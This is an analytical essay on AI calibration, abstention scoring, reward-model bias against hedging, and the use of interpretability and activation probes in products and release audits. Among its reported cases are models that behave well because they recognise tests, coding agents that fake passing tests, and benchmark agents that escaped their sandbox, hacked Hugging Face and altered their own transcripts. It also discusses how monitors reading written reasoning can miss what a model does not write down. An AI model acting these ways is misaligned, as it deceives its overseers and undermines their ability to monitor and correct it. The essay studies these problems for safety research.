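Calibration improved along with capability, but discrimination, which a product needs in order to abstain on the right tasks, improved less reliably. In customer service, most agents would have gained nothing by declining the tasks they were least confident about, because their confidence did not help predict which tasks they had got right. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only exceptions, and their advantage was modest.

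The study deliberately leaves out attacks, so its high robustness scores cover only accidents and ordinary variation. It also uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability, a use that Ren and colleagues criticise. Because that score tends to improve with accuracy, it should have exaggerated the growth in reliability, which makes the finding of only a small overall gain more convincing. For the same reason, a rise in the predictability score is weak evidence of better calibration, and the separate figures for calibration and discrimination are more informative.

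Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can safely claim to be certain. But current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until that changes, two agents that each succeed 80% of the time can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails on the same fifth of tasks, a company can send those tasks to a person, but if it fails at random, someone has to check all of its work.

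### Did capability do it, or did safety training?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that capability was the cause, because newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training. If a company enlarges its model every year and also trains it on more attacks, capability and robustness will rise together even if size contributes nothing to robustness.

Companies do this kind of training. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI used an automated attacker to generate malicious prompts and trained GPT-5.6 on them, and it had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. Rabanser and colleagues think the uneven progress they found suggests deliberate work on calibration and safety. If so, the improvement still counts against the claim of underprovision, but because companies funded the research, not because models improved without it.

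The same problem affects the capabilities score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores across twelve newer benchmarks, so summarising capability in one number still works well. But this pattern is equally consistent with one underlying ability and with several separate abilities that improve together over time.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. The pattern did not hold across developers. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar capability scores. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training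 matter more than its raw capability.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that, within a single developer's models, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks averaged only 0.26 and was sometimes negative. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for more than half of the remaining variation. They warn that each developer contributed few models and that the results don't prove a cause. But the results do suggest that a company's choice of what to work on makes a large difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models become robust to attacks without dedicated work.

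A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, give half the models at each size the same safety training, and test all of them on tasks matched to their ability. Comparing the models without safety training across sizes would show the effect of scale alone, and comparing them with the other half would show what the research adds. Companies with large computing budgets could run this experiment most easily, but they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

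### Why interpretability is harder to test this way

Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks. A new dataset alone would not solve this problem. Researchers can measure calibration or resistance to attacks from a model's outputs and run the same test on every model. Interpretability is about how well people understand the computation behind those outputs, so any score depends on the tools and the people as well as the model. If a method explains one network better than another, the first network may be simpler, or the method may just suit it better.

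The researcher would also need access to the internals of every model in the comparison, which outsiders don't have for most closed commercial models. Grading an explanation requires knowing the right answer. Researchers can check whether a model's answer in a calibration test was correct, but for a large network, usually nobody knows what computation a correct explanation would describe.

In an easier test, models would explain their own answers and people would rate the explanations. More capable models would probably score well because they produce clearer and better-informed text. But a fluent explanation can be fabricated, so scores could rise quickly without people understanding the models any better. To avoid this, a benchmark would have to check explanations against the model itself, for instance by using them to predict how its behaviour changes when researchers alter a particular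 part of the network.

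## Do AI products tell users when they are unsure?

Deliberate training can improve a model's calibration, but users benefit only if the product then indicates its uncertainty or declines to answer, and often it does neither. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that such plausible false statements, which they call hallucinations, begin in the first stage of training and survive the later stages because most tests reward guessing.

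### How scoring rewards guessing

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Their proof turns a text generator into a judge of statements, which accepts every statement to which the generator gives more than a certain probability. If that judge can't tell true birthdays from false ones, the generator will also produce false ones. When false statements far outnumber true ones and the generator is well calibrated, its error rate is at least about twice the judge's. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text badly.

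Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. However, most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday earns the point 1 time in 365 and abstaining never does, so a developer who wants a high score wants a model that guesses.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

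p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% it expects 0.2 points and should answer. The break-even point is 75%. A penalty of 1 would put it at 50%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows apply different penalties to the published results:

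| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models do worse than a program that always answers "I don't know". GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions and answered more of the rest incorrectly than correctly.

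Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" can still score below an answer that contains hallucinations. They don't think another specialised hallucination test would help much, because a cautious model would still score worse on all the others. They would rather have mainstream benchmarks include the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, as some exams for people do, including India's engineering entrance exam. If the penalty isn't stated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, because the best level of caution depends on the penalty.

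Some evidence suggests that right-or-wrong scoring affects models' behaviour as well as their rankings. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a 2025 benchmark of 20 datasets on which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Such training typically rewards right answers but not declining to answer. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

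### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Many questions have no answer key, so developers also train chatbots with reward models, which score answers. A reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that honestly express doubt, training will tend to make the chatbot stop expressing it.

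*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores could reward a chatbot more for saying plainly that Australia's capital is Sydney than for giving the right answer, Canberra, with a hedge.

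The researchers also found a simple correction:

1. Record the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers.
2. Subtract the average for the plain versions from the average for the hedged ones. The result is a direction that represents hedging.
3. For each new answer, remove the part of the internal state that lies along this direction, then calculate the score.

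After the correction, the reward models favoured plain answers on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers where they couldn't. Their accuracy on a general test did not fall significantly. The method needs little labelled data and no retraining, so this bias is cheap to reduce. But the leading companies use private reward models, which could be better or worse than the five tested.

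### Instructing a model to be careful

A downstream firm usually can't retrain the model it rents, but it can write instructions for it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of that year questions in school mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 99%. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question.

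Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a different prompt. They offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence figure and added five principles, such as telling the truth. The questions came from PopQA, which emphasises obscure facts. For GPT-5 mini, the published rates work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

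| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| Points, confidence and principles | 364 | 200 | 436 |

Zong and colleagues consider the second prompt too cautious because it led GPT-5 mini to withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. But with this prompt, the model gave 138 fewer right answers and 136 fewer wrong ones than with theirs. The second prompt is therefore better if a wrong answer does noticeably more harm than a right answer does good. It was useless with a small Llama model, which answered only 0.2% of the questions.

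Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. The GPT-5 mini results show that this conclusion is too strong, at least for obscure facts. One likely reason for the difference is that Zong and colleagues rewarded the models for abstaining, whereas the earlier test gave no reward for it. When they removed parts of their prompt in turn, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. A downstream firm has to test each prompt on each model, because the same sentence can make one model usefully cautious and stop another from answering.

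### Training a model to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues also changed the training itself. They rewarded a small model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. On difficult mathematics problems, the results depended on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty during training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
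| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Training with a penalty of 1 lost one right answer for every five wrong answers it avoided, which almost any customer would accept. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each additional wrong answer avoided. A hospital might accept that, but it would annoy a student doing homework.

A provider that sells one model to both therefore has a problem. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but it responded only weakly. Separate models for each level of risk worked better. They can also save money if a company sends each question to the most cautious model first and passes it to a less cautious one only if the first abstains. On the mathematics problems, this method was 90% accurate with an average of 1.58 queries per question, close to the accuracy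 of a majority vote among 16 answers.

The right reward for abstaining is hard to find. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, one model cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. The other abstained on every question. On open-ended mathematics, reward alone did not teach this second model to abstain, because it almost never said "I don't know" and so was almost never rewarded for it. Showing it examples of abstention beforehand solved that problem, but it then gave fewer right answers. The tests used only about 100 questions, so small differences in the results could be chance.

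Getting the skill to carry over to new kinds of question is harder. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, training on one set of medical questions carried over to another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had mixed results in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They left a 14-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each of its answers was right. The system showed an answer only if that estimate was above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

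On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used in training, the selector did better than a calibrated version of the model's own confidence. It answered 30.9% of the questions, up from 20.2%, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, down from 23.0%. The team then tested it on NQ-Open, another factual question set, without recalibrating. Using the selector still led to fewer errors than using the model's own confidence, but at the 65% threshold only about 54% of its answers were right, and it would have scored better under the experiment's rule by abstaining every time.

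Conformal prediction has the same weakness when new cases differ from the old ones. A firm whose customers keep asking similar questions can fit a selector to its own records and refit it regularly. The provider of a general chatbot can't do this as easily, because its users' questions vary more.

Terven and colleagues also tried to train the answering model directly, with several versions of a penalised reward, but the differences between versions were inconsistent across training runs. They point out that if none of the sampled answers to a question is an abstention, the penalty for answering lowers every score equally, so the model doesn't learn from it when to abstain. Jha and colleagues had a similar difficulty with mathematics.

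### How far companies have adopted these methods

Many methods have been published, so the next question is whether companies use them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is largely OpenAI research, and GPT-5-thinking-mini gives fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, which suggests that the company also acted on the problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models also rank admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong.

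In products, the most visible result is abstention. A confidence figure is harder for a downstream firm to get. Zong and colleagues wanted to use the probabilities that models assign to each piece of text, but could not get them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they rented through the providers' interfaces. A firm in the same position has to rely on stated confidence or on repeated answers, and it pays for each answer. Even a rough figure can be useful, since GPT-5 mini did slightly better when Zong and colleagues withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence than when they used their own prompt, at the same number of answers.

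Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, is a good example of disclosure. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. The company tested Mythos 5.1 without web access on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 per question. The card also breaks the results down into right, wrong and abstained, so a buyer can recalculate the score with a different penalty for wrong answers.

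Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These roughly cancelled out, leaving its score slightly lower but within the margin of error. The two models therefore do about equally well for a customer who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. For a customer who sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 3, the newer model is worse on this test, even though it is right more often.

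*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience index and for factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving wrong answers when they could admit ignorance. A model can top the index by knowing a great deal, even if it guesses at most of what it doesn't know. Scores on such tests have risen, though. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index, also with a penalty of 1, on which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero.

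Some disclosures contain no calibration figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November system card, which describes the newest model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise with teams of scientists. The model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A scientist who asks it for research ideas would want to know this, but is unlikely to read the system card first.

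The September card also reports that Anthropic studied conversations flagged by its monitoring, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some, this activity indicated that a caveat was important, but the answer left it out. Most of these conversations came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had selected them because they looked worrying, so they don't show how often the model omits such caveats from its answers to users.

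Companies can also leave out the uncertainty in their own test results. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a newsletter post about the statistician's views, criticized system cards for generally giving single figures without error bars. Ted Sanders of OpenAI had replied on Gelman's blog that the company measured error bars internally. He attributed their absence from publications to convention, laziness and the need to write for a wide audience. These error bars describe the uncertainty of a test score rather than of an answer, but this is still a case of a company using a method without disclosing the results. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives error bars for many of its results.

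Adoption is uneven in these examples. Leading models abstain more than some of their predecessors did, and at least one company publishes abstention rates, but a firm building on a rented model may still have no access to that model's probabilities. The examples come from two of the largest developers, so they don't show what share of AI products report uncertainty.

### Why don't products show more uncertainty?

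The computation required is the weakest explanation. Terven and colleagues trained their selector three times in under two hours total on one small machine, and using it adds one scoring step per answer. A larger model would need more computation, but companies already spend heavily on this stage of training, and changing the reward doesn't require a new kind of model. OpenAI points out that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. Computation is a better explanation where a method needs many answers to each question or a separate model for each level of risk.

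Unreliable methods explain more of why companies don't show users how confident a model is. If a confidence figure works on trivia but not on the next set of questions, a company has good reason not to show it to the public. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer service tests, most agents' confidence was similarly unhelpful. Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that some professional uncertainty can't be reduced to a percentage, such as a doctor's uncertainty about whether to document possible domestic abuse. There, "70% confident" might be less useful than a sentence about what the doctor should consider. Still, unreliability can't explain why a reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant one, or why a model answers every question when a wrong answer loses 100 points.

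Badly designed benchmarks can explain that second failure. Changing a scoring rule costs almost nothing compared with training a model, but everyone has to change together, because a company that makes its model abstain more will drop in the usual rankings while its rivals keep guessing. The newsletter post on Gelman describes testing standards as close to a public good, which companies have no strong incentive to supply. If so, the shortage here is more of a shared way to score models than of research on uncertainty.

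But benchmarks are only part of the explanation. On a multiple-choice test, a model can choose option B, add that it is 60% sure, and still get the point if B is correct. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore discourages abstention much more than it discourages showing a confidence figure. Ravikumar also distinguishes between incentives in the training signal, in the selection of models for release and in the design of the product. Better benchmarks would mainly affect which models are released. They would affect the training signal only where developers train on the benchmark's questions, and the company would still decide how to design the product.

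Reward models learn from people's choices, so the higher scores they give confident answers are indirect evidence that people prefer such answers. But in ordinary text, confident answers may be right more often than hesitant ones, so a reward model could learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality even if the people choosing cared only about accuracy. A choice between two free answers also doesn't show what a business would pay for, especially if the person choosing never finds out which answer was right.

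Judging by weather forecasts, people can accept uncertainty when they get feedback. Forecasters have long given the chance of rain as a percentage, and anyone can see the next day whether it rained. Chatbot users often don't discover an error until much later, if at all, so they have little opportunity to learn which product's warnings of uncertainty are reliable.

OpenAI released a model that abstained on 52% of a factual test, giving up a little accuracy. The release suggests there is at least some demand for models that admit uncertainty. Anthropic's newer model, however, moved toward abstaining less. Both releases are consistent with companies trying to find how much caution their customers will tolerate, which may be less than would be best for the people affected by wrong answers.

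A natural experiment could help show whether leaderboard scoring or weak demand better explains why models guess when they are unsure. If the most popular leaderboards began to penalise errors and new models then abstained more in everyday use, the old scoring rules had probably discouraged companies from training models to abstain. If the new models abstained more only when a question stated a penalty, and kept guessing for ordinary users, weak demand would be the more likely cause.

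## Is interpretability used in products and in decisions to release models?

Companies use interpretability research, although chatbot users see very little of it. Engineers use it to debug models, Anthropic examines its models' internals before releasing them, and Google uses signals from inside Gemini to detect misuse. It is harder to establish how much any of this changes what companies release.

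### Explanation tools in ordinary companies

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) is the best-known study of everyday use, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It reported on two sets of interviews. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led one set of about twenty interviews with technology and finance teams that did not yet use such tools, asking where explanations might help. The main set covered how organisations already used explanations, who read them and how people judged their quality. About a third of the people in the main set worked for non-profits, including universities and think tanks, and the rest worked for companies.

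"Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment" found that engineers used explanations to debug models more often than affected people received them. One likely reason is that an engineer can tolerate a flawed explanation because she can test it. If a saliency map suggests that a model recognises boats by the ocean, she can try the model on a boat in a car park, then add similar photographs to the training data. Someone who has been refused a loan can't test an explanation this way. The engineer's use also pays for itself by improving the product, whereas the loan applicant usually isn't the model's buyer.

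The interviewees were not a random sample of firms, so the study can't show what share of companies used explanations. It also predates modern chatbots, but debugging is still an obvious use for newer tools. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, described how the start-up Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that targeted those examples while keeping the wider gains from training. A developer would want to do this even if it cared only about its own customers.

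### Examining a model before release

Interpretability's clearest effect on release testing has been to show when a test has stopped working. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested. Its answers look the same whether or not that is the reason, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Anthropic handled this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The authors work at Google DeepMind, so this is a competitor's account. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic's interpretability team then did the following:

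1. They found a direction in the model's internal state that represented awareness of being tested, much like the direction for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.
2. They subtracted this direction while the model worked through the tests, which partly suppressed the awareness.
3. They measured its behaviour again. The rate of misalignment was now roughly 8%.

The 8% comes from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with real users. Even for the tests, it could be too low, because the model may still have had some awareness that it was being tested. It could also be too high, because changing a model's internal state can disrupt its behaviour for reasons unrelated to that awareness. Such experiments therefore need a comparison with random changes of the same size. Still, the original 0% was clearly misleading, and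 reading the model's answers would not have revealed why.

A newer tool turns a model's internal states into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first receives activations, the numbers that make up the internal state at one moment, and describes them in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

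A description must be informative to score well, but the training does not require it to be true or even readable. The pair could in principle develop a private code, or mix accurate statements with invented ones. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

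By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting how often its models' awareness of being tested was connected to their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

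cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters for comparing models. Suppose two models misbehave in 1% of transcripts when they are aware of a test and in 5% otherwise. If the older one is aware in 32% of transcripts, its measured rate is 3.7%. If the newer one is aware in 43%, its rate is 3.3%. The newer model looks safer, but it has only become better at spotting tests. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gave at least a rough estimate of the effect on behaviour, which is more useful to a reader than the frequency of awareness alone.

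Anthropic's audits since 2025 have included these findings from inside a model:

| Model | What researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether its good behaviour depended on recognising a test | Misalignment of roughly 8% instead of 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Beliefs that it did not state | Unspoken awareness of being tested |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | What lay behind conversations that monitoring had flagged | Some caveats that seemed important internally but were missing from the answer |
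| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Whether awareness of a test shaped its choices | A connection in 43% of audit transcripts |

Anthropic released all four models. According to Cheema, the company acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits how far it can trust its own safety results. This documented effect on confidence is a use of interpretability in a release decision, but a weaker one than stopping a release or sending a model back for retraining.

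In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the models' behavior influenced this rating more than interpretability findings did.

Other developers have tools that could support similar audits. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes collecting 35 pairs of good and bad answers that a misaligned model gave to the same prompts. Its researchers calculated which internal features contributed more to the bad answers and examined the top 100. Many had plainly relevant labels, such as "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". It would be straightforward to run this comparison before release on a model that gave both kinds of answer. But the method needs examples of the bad behaviour to start from, so it is better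 at explaining known faults than finding new ones.

All four audits come from Anthropic, which also dominated the 2024 count of interpretability papers, so the audits are poor evidence of what the rest of the industry does.

### Probes in working products

The interpretability method with the best-documented use in a product is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. A simple probe for harmful requests works as follows:

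1. Collect texts that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run the main model on each text and record its activations.
3. Find a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones.
4. When a user writes something new, calculate the same sum and convert it into a probability.

In symbols, for activations h, weights w and a constant b, the probability is

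1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose the activations were only three numbers, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.8, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and b = −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, which gives a probability of 90%. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Probes are cheap to run because they reuse activations that the main model has already computed to answer the user. The usual alternative is to have a separate language model read the whole conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al.) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized monitoring models while using about a millionth of the computation.

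McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on artificial examples and found that they worked well on varied real data. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probes failed when conditions in a commercial product differed from training in important ways, especially when probes trained on short texts were applied to long ones.

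Long texts can cause problems for probes. If a probe averages its readings over a whole text, a harmful passage of 50 words in a document of 10,000 makes up only 0.5% of the average. If it takes the highest reading instead, the long document gives it 10,000 chances of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe to handle long inputs. They got the best accuracy at low cost by combining probes with a language model instructed to classify conversations, and Google used their findings when it deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

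An example with invented numbers shows why combining a probe with a language model helps. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful conversations and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy many innocent customers. If a language model checks only the flagged conversations, it reads about 2% of the traffic. If it catches 95% of the harmful conversations it checks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system ends up with 855 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. The drawback is that the language model never checks the 100 harmful conversations the probe missed.

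A probe can detect something without explaining it, and it may rely on a superficial clue, such as a writing style common in the harmful training examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried an approach that is easier to interpret, using models whose internals are public. They picked individual neurons whose function they could describe and used them as detectors without further training. These neurons generally beat keyword search at finding harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to block misuse will therefore often choose the trained classifier and learn less about its model.

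### When something goes wrong

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) examined their evidence in a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*. It consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, plus a message board.

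This evidence was imperfect because the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A record of the agents' activations would have been valuable, because an agent can't rewrite its activations as easily as a text file. But Henry found that neither METR's 91 pages nor OpenAI's 51 contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

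Researchers can sometimes recover activations later by running the same text through the same model. This fails if the model is unavailable and gives the wrong activations if someone has altered the text. To use interpretability in an investigation like this one, a company would have to save activations or run probes at the time.

OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but that system was not running. Using this simpler safeguard might have prevented the harm without further interpretability research.

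The incident seems to have increased OpenAI's interest in the field. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* describes several conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, while staff were trying to understand what had caused the breaches. OpenAI was only exploring a purchase, and Goodfire also sells its tools for biology and robotics. But a possible price of more than $5 billion strongly suggests that interpretability has commercial value.

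### The dispute over practical value

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, is the best-known case for investing more in interpretability. He compared the goal to an MRI scan. Researchers would examine a finished model for a wide range of faults, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks, fix what they found, then scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

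His optimism rested partly on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding combinations of neurons that match recognisable concepts. Anthropic had found more than 30 million of these "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3%. More recently, its researchers had traced how features work together. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

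Amodei accepted that such maps don't reduce risk by themselves. As an example of practical use, he described an exercise in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, though the teams might have found the fault without them.

The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the field's basic assumption that researchers can explain a model's behaviour by reducing it to small mechanisms people understand. They pointed out that Google DeepMind researchers had just given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until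 then their leading approach. Hendrycks's 2021 paper on unsolved problems had called for tools for looking inside models, so he was not against doing so in general.

Both companies have since moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team had switched from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

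This seems to partly vindicate the critics, because the teams that knew most about the ambitious programme chose to put less into it. But it doesn't show that reading a model's internals is of little use. Lindsey attributed the change to a more pressing need for such work. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also spends more time investigating incidents, where a central question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

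The remaining disagreement is largely about whether useful tools depend on deep understanding. Sonnet 4.5's test awareness and Gemini's probes suggest that they often don't, since researchers needed to find only one relevant direction or signal. Amodei's scan would have to do much more, because it is meant to find faults nobody has thought to look for. The best evidence that this is possible still comes from artificial exercises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their tool were better than the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, even without its training data. However, faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

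### Which uses would companies pay for anyway?

Companies have reason to adopt several of these uses even if they don't care about outsiders. Tracing a fault to the training examples that caused it saves engineers time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that catch agents cheating on a task while they work. When a coding agent fakes a passing test, the customer is usually the first person harmed. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so its results may favour its products, but the existence of such a business is evidence of private demand.

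Other uses depend more on who bears the harm:

| Use | Who benefits most | Would a company pay for it without concern for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing faults to training data | The developer and its customers | Yes |
| Catching agents that cheat on tasks | Customers | Yes |
| Checking whether good behaviour depends on being tested | Customers and outsiders | In part |
| Detecting misuse by customers | Outsiders | Only as far as reputation and law require |
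| Checking whether a model still has dangerous knowledge | Outsiders | Probably very little |

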